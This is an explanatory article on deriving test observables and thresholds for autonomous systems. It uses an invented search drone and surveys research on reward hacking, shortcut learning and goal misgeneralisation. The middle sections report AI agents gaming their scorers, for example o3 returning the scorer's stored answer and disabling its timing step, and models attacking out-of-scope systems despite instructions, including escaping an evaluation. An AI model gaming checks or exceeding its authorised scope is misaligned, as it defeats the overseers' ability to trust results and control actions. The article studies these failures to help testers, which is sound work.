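# Choosing observables to test whether an autonomous system meets its performance thresholds

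## What testers check when the system chooses its own method

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that receives a goal and works out for itself how to reach it. Examples include driverless cars, undersea survey craft and drones that search an area on their own. Before anyone relies on such a system, testers have to find out whether it does its job well enough, and in which circumstances. They give it tasks, record what happens and compare the results with the buyer's written requirements.

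Engineers have no agreed definition of autonomy. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the IEEE, an international association of engineers, uses a short definition that suits testers, in which people tell the system what to achieve and "the system itself decides how to achieve it". The paper adds some characteristics that have fair consensus. The system makes independent decisions in pursuit of a goal, with little human intervention, in surroundings that are complex and hard to predict. Great intelligence is not one of these characteristics. The group calls a robot in an assembly plant automated rather than autonomous, even if it works alone and cleverly, because the plant controls its surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict everything it does.

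### A search drone and the basic terms

Take an invented case. A weather service wants a drone that finds small instrument packages after they have come down by parachute in open country. For the tests, a crew drives out and plants ten markers of about the same size in a fenced area. The drone has a camera, a map of the boundary and software that has learned from earlier practice flights. It chooses its own route. A flight, or sortie, succeeds if the drone

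- correctly reports at least 9 of the 10 markers within 60 minutes,
- makes at most one false report, and
- never leaves the test area.

The service will accept the drone if at least 90% of its sorties succeed.

Each sortie is a *run*, one complete trial of the system on one task under recorded conditions. The share of sorties that succeed is a *measure*, a quantity testers use to judge performance. Its *threshold*, the lowest acceptable value, is 90%.

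An *observable* is something testers can record during or after a run, with a stated instrument, unit and time of recording. One example is the drone's distance from the boundary, which a satellite-navigation logger records in metres every second. The *oracle* is the rule, program or person that decides whether a run passed. Here it could be a short program that compares the drone's reports with the positions the crew surveyed when it planted the markers. That survey is the *ground truth*, a record of what really happened that is independent of the system under test.

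The *operating conditions* are the places, weather, tasks and other circumstances in which the system has to be acceptable. Car engineers use the term "operational design domain" for much the same thing. The definition that Leahy and colleagues quote covers restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. For the drone, the weather service would probably list terrain, light and wind, but would be unlikely to think of tyre tracks.

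### Measures of effectiveness and measures of performance

Defence testers distinguish measures of performance from measures of effectiveness. *Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems* (Middleton, 2021) gives the usual American definitions. A *measure of performance* describes what the system itself can do, such as its speed, payload, range or time on station. A *measure of effectiveness* describes whether the mission succeeded when people used the system in its expected environment, alongside any other equipment the mission needs. Several measures of performance may relate to a single measure of effectiveness.

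The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends that testers judge an autonomous system mainly by its effectiveness in a mission, and its AI components mainly by measures of performance. Testers can collect these measures before anyone has a particular use in mind.

The drone's recognition software can detect 90% of markers and still not find enough of them in 90% of sorties. Suppose the drone flies over all ten markers and each detection is independent of the others. The chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the chance of finding exactly nine is 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.39. The drone therefore finds enough markers in roughly 74% of sorties, well below the 90% threshold. To reach that threshold, the software would have to detect nearly 95% of markers, and no sortie that found enough markers could fail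 because of a late finish, a false report or a flight over the fence.

So a good component does not guarantee a successful mission. A mission can also succeed despite a poor component because something else did that component's work, and this case causes more trouble here.

*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) also recommends mission outcomes, with supporting data, as the best way to evaluate a whole system. It notes that black-box techniques, in which testers look only at inputs and outputs, often suit whole systems better, while white-box techniques, which need the source code or a model of the system, suit components. This advice is sensible, but a black-box test that records little besides mission outcomes reveals almost nothing about how the system produced them.

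### Verification and validation

Testers also distinguish *verification*, which checks whether a system meets its requirements, from *validation*, which checks whether those requirements were the right ones. In the Department of Defense's wording, validation checks whether the system meets the sponsor's operational need in the most realistic environment achievable.

Traditional practice mostly addressed each question in a separate stage. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes how test teams in the US Department of the Air Force worked from a master plan that contained thresholds and evaluation criteria, and compared expected with actual performance. In developmental testing, they checked the technical specifications. In operational testing, representative personnel used the system in realistic conditions, and the testers judged whether it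 could accomplish its mission. A system that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing.

The National Academies conclude that this procedure worked well for most weapon systems for some seventy years but fails for AI. It is too slow, because its stages run one after another while developers have to retrain models repeatedly. A second problem matters more for choosing observables. A model in service is certain to meet conditions that were not in its training data and to behave in ways nobody anticipated. In those cases, testers have no expected performance to compare with the actual performance.

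### Why testers could once take the method for granted

Leaving the method open is an established practice in defence procurement. Under US military standards, a detail specification fixes materials and construction methods, while a performance specification sets out the required results and how to check them, but not how to achieve them. Middleton notes that defence buyers generally prefer performance specifications because they leave contractors free to innovate.

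The designers of conventional equipment had chosen its method before it reached the test range, and they could explain it from their drawings. A trained operator provided whatever judgement the mission needed. As Middleton describes it, everyone assumed that a human controlled the system and supplied the tactics, and many of the old measures were physical, such as weight, speed, range and explosive force. A tester of a search aircraft could measure its endurance and the sharpness of its camera and leave the searching to the crew. If the crew had noticed tyre tracks leading to every marker, they would have understood that the tracks were an accident of the test and told the testers at the debriefing.

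The Department of Defense observes that concepts of operations, the documents that describe how forces will use a system, have traditionally left many assumptions unstated because human readers could infer them. For an autonomous system, these documents have to spell out those assumptions for the designer of its behaviour and for its testers.

Planning software makes a system's actions harder to predict. A planner assembles a sequence of actions during the mission, based on its goal and its current model of the surroundings. The engineers who wrote the planner can read its code, but the sequence depends on the situation and may be one they never considered.

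Ellis and colleagues describe machine learning as a program learning to complete a task without anyone having written exact instructions for the solution beforehand. They give the example of an agent that learns to move about a grid. Its programmer believes it has learned to go to the goal cell, but that cell is green, and the agent may have learned only to go to a green cell. Both rules lead to the same place as long as the goal stays green. Testers could not tell the rules apart by running the agent a thousand more times on the same grid, but they probably could with one run in which the green colour is moved to another cell.

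After a string of successful sorties, an engineer lays the drone's logged flight paths over an aerial photograph and sees that it has been following the tyre tracks of the crew that planted the markers. A crew had also driven to every marker on the practice flights, so following tracks reliably led to reward. The test record correctly shows that the drone reported the markers on time, made no more false reports than the rules allow and stayed inside the fence. It therefore passes verification, because it meets the requirement as written. It fails validation because the packages it must find in real use come down by parachute and leave no tyre tracks.

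At workshops in 2015 and 2019, American defence testers listed "Requirements and Measures" among the challenges of testing autonomy. Middleton wrote in 2021 that no historical measures existed for a system's perception, reasoning, deciding or planning, because the existing measures were meant for people. In 2025 the Department of Defense still considered requirements for autonomous behaviour often intractable, although it considered requirements for hardware, power and communications tractable.

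### False passes and false fails

A sortie along the tyre tracks is a *false pass*, a run that the oracle scores as a success although the system did not achieve the requirement's purpose. A *false fail* is a run that the oracle scores as a failure although the system did what was needed, by a method the test did not allow for.

Middleton gives an example of a false fail, though he does not use the term. An unmanned ground vehicle must keep its place in a formation, and testers measure the percentage of mission time it spends in position. A vehicle that leaves its place to avoid a real obstacle scores lower, although it may be working as intended. Middleton would rather have testers record the actual spacing over time, the spacing the vehicle perceived, and its safety warnings. They could then tell a necessary detour from a perception error or a safety limit that should not have applied.

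After a false pass, the weather service might tighten the drone's test by requiring it to fly over a minimum share of the test area, on the assumption that a proper search would do so. Suppose that sorties along the tracks cover between 15% and 45% of the area, while genuine searches cover between 35% and 95%, because a good searcher doesn't linger over a pond or over bare gravel that it can inspect from one end. The effect of the rule depends on where the service sets the minimum.

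| Minimum share of area covered | Sorties along the tracks | Genuine searches |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | All pass | All pass |
| 30% | Some pass | All pass |
| 40% | Some pass | Some fail |
| 50% | All fail | More fail |

No setting of the limit eliminates both false passes and false fails, because the two kinds of sortie overlap on the observable that the rule uses. Moving the limit reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, the testers need an observable that separates the two kinds of sortie, or a test area where following the tracks no longer helps the system.

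The same trade-off arises when people write requirements. The Department of Defense gives the example of a robot arm that must grasp a tool while avoiding other objects in its workspace. If engineers write that the arm shall not contact objects and also that it shall grasp the tool, the requirements contradict each other, and an oracle that applies them literally will fail every successful grasp. If they forbid contact only with listed objects, the list cannot include everything that may turn up on the bench, so the arm can knock over an unlisted object and still pass. Some teams then remove every behavioural requirement except the highest-level goal because they consider the rest untestable. This leaves the designer without enough to work from and the tester with little to check.

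Middleton tends towards detailed requirements. His improved requirement for the formation vehicle sets its lateral distance from the nearest friendly vehicle at 400 to 800 metres and its longitudinal distance at 600 to 1,200 metres. It must also start and stop within 10 seconds of that vehicle and match its speed to within 5 metres per second and its direction to within 10 degrees. A tester can check every clause, which is an improvement on "maintain assigned formation position". But the clause on direction partly prescribes a method. A vehicle that took an easier line across broken ground and kept its distance throughout could still fail on its heading, whether or not that mattered to the troops it was screening.

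The two errors are rarely equally serious. A false pass may put into service a drone that finds nothing when there are no tracks to follow. A false fail sends a useful drone back to its developers, who may then train it to fly the search pattern the testers expected, even if its own method was better.

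## How learned systems meet a measure in ways nobody specified

The search drone learned to follow tyre tracks, though nobody programmed it to. Its developers had the software make practice flights, scored each flight by the markers it reported, and ran an algorithm that made the actions in high-scoring flights more likely next time. Engineers call this procedure *reinforcement learning*. The score is the *reward*, and the rule by which the software picks an action in each situation is its *policy*.

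The habit could have started by accident. On early flights the drone wanders almost at random and comes within sight of, say, two markers. On a few flights it drifts along a track and comes within sight of eight. The algorithm strengthens whatever the software did on those flights, so the drone drifts along tracks more often and earns higher scores, which strengthens the habit further. A track is also much easier to learn from than a marker, because it stays in view for minutes, while a marker fills a few pixels for a second or two.

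The algorithm receives only the score, so it has no information about why the weather service wants the markers found. Many policies earn the same score. The developers pictured a drone that scans the ground and recognises markers, but a drone that follows tracks would score just as well. So would one that had memorised a few hiding places, if the crew kept reusing them. Training produces whichever high-scoring policy it finds and can improve.

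Researchers have names for four ways in which this can mislead a tester:

- *Reward hacking*: the measure omits something its authors wanted, and the system scores well without it.
- *Shortcut learning*: the system relies on a cue that works only in the training or test setting.
- *Goal misgeneralisation*: the system has learned a goal that matched the intended one in training and parts from it elsewhere.
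- *Underspecification*: training can produce several models with equal test scores that behave differently in use.

A better measure can fix reward hacking. But shortcut learning, goal misgeneralisation and underspecification can occur even when the measure is right, because developers trained or tested the system in too narrow a range of circumstances.

### Reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) recounts a 2016 case in which a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. It also mentions a robot from 2017 that was supposed to grasp an object. A reward model, a program that had learned to judge the robot's performance, scored its attempts through a camera. The robot moved between the camera and the object, and the reward model scored this as a grasp. A second camera at the side would probably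 have shown the gap between the robot and the object.

Current AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools, also meet measures in ways nobody specified, by exploiting the programs that score them. METR, a research organisation that measures what such agents can do, describes tests of OpenAI's o3 model in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 had to write a very fast program for a calculation. The scorer worked out the right answer beforehand, then timed the program and compared the results. o3's program looked up the scorer's stored answer and returned it, and disabled a step that the scorer needed for correct timing. The record showed a correct result in almost no time, although the program had calculated nothing.

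Ignorance doesn't explain o3's behaviour, though it could explain the boat's, since the boat's software had no general knowledge of what a race is. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for this task adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR also points out that a model earns no reward for its score in an evaluation. More likely, o3 had learned such methods in training, where they did earn reward, and carried them over to tests that looked similar.

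### When a system can hack a proxy

Every practical measure leaves something out, so it would help to know which omissions are dangerous. Skalse and colleagues worked this out mathematically for reinforcement learning. They compare the true reward, which covers everything the owner cares about, with a *proxy*, the reward that the system actually learns from. Write J_true(π) for the true reward that a policy π earns on average, and J_proxy(π) for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

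J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Changing from π to π′ then raises the proxy score but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although it is worth 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that omissions are harmless as long as their combined value is no greater than that of any single thing the measure includes.

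A proxy that blurs differences in value can cause the same trouble as one that leaves things out. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy counts each as 1. Any two rooms are worth more than any one, so the proxy never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

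In these examples the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it may also act at random, even the proxy that ignores only the kitchen becomes hackable. A robot that has a 50% chance of cleaning the attic each day, and cleans nothing else, earns an average of 0.5 a day on both rewards. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1 a day. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward but halves the true one.

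The main theorem extends this to all policies, including random ones. A proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks nothing. Skalse and colleagues give a short argument for policies that may depend on what has happened so far. It starts with one policy that is best under both rewards and another that is worst under both. The mixture π_λ follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, both rewards rise steadily, so any policy π has the same true reward as some mixture π_α and the same proxy reward as some mixture π_β. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them beats π on one reward and loses to it on the other, which makes the rewards hackable. Unhackable rewards therefore need α = β for every policy, which means they rank all policies alike.

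The theorem still holds when we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy score. A restriction that does help is limiting the system to a finite list of policies. For any true reward and any such list with real differences between its policies, at least one useful proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. A drone that had to choose from twenty approved search patterns would be easier to measure safely, but it couldn't find a better one outside that list.

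The theorem gives testers reason to watch for reward hacking, but a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, because it counts any two policies that the rewards rank differently, including policies that training would hardly ever reach. For example, they note that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some experiments, the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, and then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept climbing. Good results from an early version of a system are therefore weak evidence about a version with more training.

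*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what a buyer would ask. The definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

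For the drone, the base policy could be the ground crew that now collects the packages. Suppose the crew finds 70% of them. A drone that finds 95% of the markers in the test but only 40% of real packages would count as reward hacking. It would not count if the drone found 80% of real packages, even if tyre tracks had raised its test score. The weather service would still want to know about the tracks, because the test score would overstate what the drone can do.

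### Shortcuts and misplaced goals

The drone's reliance on tyre tracks is a typical shortcut. Its reward was reasonable, since the service wants it to find markers, but the practice area contained a cue that open country lacks.

Bird and Layzell reported in 2002 on a circuit produced by artificial evolution, in which a computer repeatedly varies designs and keeps the ones that score best. As Skalse and colleagues retell it, the circuit picked up radio signals from the oscillators of nearby computers instead of building an oscillator of its own. It worked near those computers but would presumably have produced nothing in a room without them.

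In goal misgeneralisation, a system remains competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. The standard experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles while running from left to right to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin earned a reward of 10 and nothing else earned any, so the reward matched the intended goal exactly. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, against a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places that the character could reach. The agent still ran through the level competently, but it often missed the coin and continued to the end.

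*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and confirms that the agent typically ignored a coin placed in the middle of the level. The reward contained no mistake, so editing it would not have helped, but changing the training levels did. When the researchers placed coins at random within the last 20% of the level during training, the resulting agent collected coins anywhere in the level. The 2021 experiments also found fewer failures as training levels became more varied. The green goal cell that Ellis and colleagues describe poses the same problem on a smaller scale, and the CoinRun result shows that a fairly small amount of variety can be enough to solve it. It is unclear whether 20% would be enough for a drone over real terrain, because a landscape can vary in far more ways than a coin in a video game.

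Shortcut learning and goal misgeneralisation overlap, and an engineer could describe the drone's reliance on tyre tracks as either. If the drone flies about aimlessly in a test without tracks, that suggests it used the tracks as a cue and never learned to search. If the crew lays false tracks that lead away from the markers, and the drone follows them skilfully to the end and back, it has in effect learned to follow tracks as a goal. The second behaviour may be more dangerous in service because it looks purposeful from a distance.

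### Models with equal scores

Two training sessions on the same data produce different models because the software starts from random values and meets its practice examples in a random order. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined such models when they score equally well on the usual test. In one case, image classifiers differed only in the random numbers that started their training. Their accuracy was almost the same on ordinary test images but varied much more on distorted ones.

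The weather service could have this problem even if its test stays the same. Suppose the developers train the drone's software five times and all five versions succeed in about 92% of sorties. Two versions may follow tracks, two may recognise the markers by shape and one may recognise them by colour. The developers ship whichever version finished last. Six months later they retrain it on more data, repeat the test and again get 92%. If the retrained version now relies on colour, the drone may fail in autumn, when the ground turns the colour of the markers, but the developers cannot tell this from the score.

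Because of underspecification, evidence about how a learned system meets a measure applies only to the model the testers flew, and they cannot assume it holds for the next version.

### How often recent agents do this

Most of the older evidence is anecdotal. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects fact-checked anecdotes from researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures by repeated selection. The evolving programs got round their designers' intentions, exposed unnoticed bugs and found unexpected solutions. According to the paper, such stories seldom reach scientific papers because researchers fix the bug, change the experiment and move on.

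The anecdotes show that the phenomenon is old and takes many forms. They can't show how common it is, because nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened, and people remember the best stories. Estimating how often it happens requires inspecting a known number of runs.

When METR tested an early version of o3, it found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of its sets of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common, or roughly 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually occurred in every run. METR suspects the difference arose because o3 could read the entire scoring program on RE-Bench, but the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and o3 ran inside different supporting software.

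METR also tried to stop o3 from cheating by adding four different instructions to one task, with 20 runs for each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and most runs still began with a plan to hack the reward. When METR presented the task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences, 14 of 20 runs still began that way. METR concedes that the story was contrived and that o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

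These rates are probably too low. METR looked for suspicious runs in two ways, by checking for improbably high scores and by having another language model read the transcripts. It compared the two methods on runs of a different model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The score check found three genuine cases and the transcript review found four, but only two cases were found by both. If the methods missed cases independently, a standard estimate of the total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five that METR found. The counts are tiny, and independence is doubtful because both methods could easily miss a subtle attempt that earned an ordinary score.

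Even a careful reader can't always classify a run. In one programming task, o3 often assumed the answers were somewhere it could reach and wrote code to read them, although there were none to find. METR decided to count these runs. Another tester could reasonably have left them out and reported a lower rate.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published comparable figures for newer models. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a run as cheating if the model takes an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach its goal by an unintended route. The tasks were security exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, in a simulated computer system. All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for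 OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 11.4% for its GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for its GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates for Anthropic's models were 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks the details of a model's training matter a good deal. It treats the figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases. The figures also include failed attempts, so they aren't rates of false passes.

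In September 2026, AISI reported a different test, run in a simulated environment that included software outside the agreed scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, carried out a complete attack on that software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

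OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond that target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none.

| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a hidden flag | Any attempt outside the scope or rules | 12.6% | No figure |
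| Simulated environment with out-of-scope software | A completed attack on that software | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Difficult or impossible tasks | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |

A buyer who saw only the bottom row would choose Astra, and one who saw only the row above it would choose Sol. The tests differ in their tasks, their instructions and what they count, so neither result refutes the other. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, cites another AISI figure for Astra, as high as 12%, from simulations that left it ambiguous whether the internet was in scope. Each of these figures describes a model in a particular set-up, so none is a general rate for that model.

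AISI says the main limitation of its simulation is that a model may notice signs of the simulation and behave differently. The error could run in either direction, since a model that concludes the targets are not real might attack more freely than it would against real ones, while one that suspects a test of its conduct might hold back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports favourable results but similarly states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

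The result also depends on what testers count. After an incident during its own security tests in July 2026, AISI searched 122 runs and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of them. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained line of activity by one agent. Counting them as 19 independent failures would exaggerate how widespread the problem was, but reporting only that 8% of runs were affected would hide how far one agent went.

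A learned system may investigate the scorer itself. When OpenAI agents broke out of a security evaluation in July 2026 and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the scorer worked, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### Unexpected methods that were good

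Training also finds unexpected methods that work better than the familiar ones. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 was so unusual that expert commentators at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

The rules of Go define winning completely, and the match used those rules, so the score measured exactly what it was meant to measure. Nobody had to ask whether AlphaGo's move 37 defeated its purpose. Few engineering requirements define success so completely. An examiner who had marked AlphaGo on its resemblance to good human play would have wrongly failed it.

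Other surprises are harder to classify. Skalse and colleagues mention Half-Cheetah, a simulated creature that researchers commonly train to run. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues reported that theirs had learned to cartwheel, and that it outperformed earlier versions by so much that it broke the simulator. Cartwheeling is fine if only speed matters, but a score from a simulator that breaks at such speeds is poor evidence that a real machine could do the same.

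In a later test, AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and deliberately planted no route by which an attacker could take it over. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra nevertheless took it over in every completed run. Taking over the network was the assigned task, so doing it by an unplanned route was a legitimate success. The designers had no route in mind, so they could not have written a pass criterion around one.

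However, Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The models broke no rule by starting where AISI had put them. The runs are good evidence of what they can do from inside such a network, but much weaker evidence of whether they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

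METR and AISI count cheating, but nobody seems to have counted unexpected solutions that are legitimate. Their monitors flag broken rules and count an unusual but legitimate solution as an ordinary success. The published rates therefore don't show what share of unexpected methods are harmful, and a tester who finds the drone doing something strange can't use them to guess whether it is a fault or an improvement.

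## Deriving observables from a requirement

To decide what to record, testers start from the purpose of the mission and work towards instruments. It is tempting to go the other way, because a drone already logs its height, speed and battery charge, but its manufacturer chose those quantities for flying and maintaining it. The derivation has five steps:

1. State what the mission is for.
2. Split it into the tasks the system performs and the decisions it makes.
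3. For each decision, ask what would differ in the world if the system made it well or badly.
4. Name an observable that captures the difference, with its instrument, unit, time of recording and test conditions.
5. Attach a threshold, if the observable needs one.

### From the purpose to the decisions

The weather service wants to recover instrument packages that have come down by parachute in open country. Finding markers in a fenced field is only the test. If the testers write down the full purpose, they are less likely to overlook the parachutes or the fact that nobody has driven to the packages before the drone arrives.

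The Department of Defense recommends operational modelling for this stage. The buyer describes the system's tasks and workflows, often as a storyboard, and asks operators and end users to check it. The weather service's storyboard would show the packages drifting down, the drone searching for them and a crew driving out to collect them. A storyboard of the test would show the crew driving to the markers before the drone searches for them. Someone comparing the two would notice the difference in order. They might still not think of tyre tracks, but they would know which part of the test to worry about. The department warns that the model is worse when the expert knowledge behind it is missing or wrong.

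The second step is to identify the decisions in the storyboard. According to the department, requirements for autonomy must define the decisions the system has to make, the knowledge it needs to make them, the criteria for judging a decision, and the operating conditions. The drone decides where to fly next, whether an object is a package, how close to the boundary it may go, and when to stop.

To decide where to fly next, the drone needs a record of where it has already searched and an estimate of how far away its camera can detect a package in the current light. A good choice brings a lot of unsearched ground into view per minute of flight. This description doesn't specify a flight pattern, so the drone can find its own.

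The list of required knowledge also helps catch shortcuts. If the drone flies straight to the nearest marker on every sortie, before seeing any of the field, it has information that was not in the requirement.

### From decisions to observables

*Autonomous Systems Challenges to Test and Evaluation* (Roske, Kohlberg and Wagner, 2012), a presentation to an American defence-industry conference, divides the next part of the work into characteristics, metrics and standards. In one of its examples, the goal is to destroy a wall. The wall's condition is the characteristic, its height or tilt is the metric, and the standard is how short or how tilted it must be to count as destroyed. Testers need that standard to score a wall that is still half standing.

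In the third step, testers ask what a bad search would change in the world, because asking what a good searcher would do tends to produce descriptions of method, such as flying in parallel lanes. The effects of a bad search are packages left in the field, wasted drives and complaints from the neighbours.

| Decision | Result of deciding badly | Observable | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to fly next | Packages stay lost | Markers correctly reported, from a comparison with the crew's survey at 60 minutes | At least 9 of 10 |
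| Whether an object is a package | The crew drives to a rock | Reports with no marker within 10 metres, from the same comparison | At most 1 |
| How near the boundary to go | The drone flies over a neighbour's land | Distance inside the boundary in metres, from a satellite-navigation logger every second | Never below 0 |
| When to stop | The crew runs out of daylight | Minutes from take-off to the last report, from the crew's clock | At most 60 |

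The details in the third column can change the result of a run. The 10-metre radius should reflect how far away a collector on foot can spot a package, which is less in long grass than on gravel. If the logger is accurate to 3 metres, a reading 2 metres from the fence, on either side, doesn't prove whether the drone stayed inside. The service has to decide beforehand how to score such readings, or buy a better logger.

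The test conditions also belong in an observable's definition. A score of nine markers out of ten at noon on mown grass is a different result from the same score at dusk in heather, even with the same instrument and unit.

### Where thresholds come from

The mission is the best source of a threshold. Suppose 280 minutes of daylight remain when the packages land on the shortest working day, and the crew needs about 20 minutes to visit each reported position. Visiting ten packages and one false report takes 11 × 20 = 220 minutes, which leaves 60 minutes for the search. If the service flies 30 missions a year and can send out a ground party after at most three failures, it needs 27 successes, or 90%.

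The thresholds also depend on one another. A drone that finds all ten packages in 35 minutes but makes two false reports fails the requirement, even though the mission would succeed because the crew would finish in 35 + 12 × 20 = 275 minutes, before dark. A threshold on the total time to collection would avoid this false fail. The service may still prefer separate limits because they are easier to check on the day, but it should know that they can fail a drone that would complete the mission.

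The Department of Defense advises buyers to require only the minimum capability they need. If detections are independent, as assumed earlier, even raising the first threshold from nine markers to ten would allow the recognition software only about a fifth as many misses. To find enough in 90% of sorties, it would have to detect about 99% of markers instead of nearly 95%.

The US military sets performance thresholds through a formal requirements process. The Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced the previous one, JCIDS, on 15 January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Testers may therefore have to trace an older system's thresholds through JCIDS documents.

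### Human performance standards

People used to do many of the missions now given to machines, so thresholds can also come from human performance. The Department of Defense describes human performance standards as measures based on established training and proficiency standards, which an autonomous system should meet or exceed. If the mission already works with people at a certain level of skill, that level is good enough, and nobody has to derive a threshold from first principles.

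The department lists several limits. A relevant human standard may not exist. Some standards are subjective and need an expert to interpret them, so two examiners may disagree. Standards written for people may also be hard to adapt to new capabilities.

Roske and colleagues object more strongly, arguing that holding a non-human system's decisions to human standards limits its potential effectiveness. They quote an earlier call for test methods that do not push such a system towards a "default 'human' solution".

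This objection applies much more to standards that copy a human method than to those that copy a human level of performance. If the present ground crew finds 70% of packages, a 70% threshold leaves the drone free to reach that level in any way. A rule taken from a manual for search pilots, such as flying parallel lanes with a 20% overlap, also dictates how the drone searches. A drone with a wider camera might do better with no overlap, yet it would fail the rule.

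The crew's 70% may also be the wrong threshold for the job. The crew may find only that many packages because it runs out of daylight, in which case the figure reflects the truck's speed more than the crew's skill at searching. A drone that matched it would miss three packages in ten, but the service's budget allows for losing only one. Matching people may also fall short for political reasons. Roske and colleagues quote the observation that society tolerates fewer errors from robots than from people.

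Tests for people also leave out knowledge that the people taking them already have. An examiner who watches a trainee find nine markers on one field can assume that the trainee knows what a marker is and would look for one on another field. The test doesn't check for this knowledge because no trainee ever lacked it. A learned system can pass the same test without it, as the drone did. Copying the human pass mark without also testing for that knowledge gives a threshold that is too easy, even if the number is high.

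*Task-based certification*, a related practice that the Department of Defense describes as gaining prominence, is modeled on how people earn qualifications rather than on their scores. Testers break the mission into tasks and certify the system for each one after it has been shown to perform that task. The drone might first be certified for open grassland in daylight and need a separate certification for woodland. The department suggests measuring accuracy, efficiency, time to completion and safety, and acknowledges that judging a complex decision can still involve some subjectivity.

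### The robot arm

Without these steps, detailed rules for the robot arm that must grasp a tool while avoiding other objects either contradict the order to grasp or protect only listed objects. Simply ordering the arm to fetch the tool "safely" gives testers nothing to measure.

The Department of Defense attributes over-detailed requirements to systems engineers who lack expertise in autonomy and specify so much that the behaviour's designer has nothing left to do. A deeper difficulty is that engineers writing a requirement cannot know in detail what situations the system will meet, and behaviour that is right in one situation may be wrong in another. For example, it is sensible for the system to push a rag out of the way, but not a full beaker.

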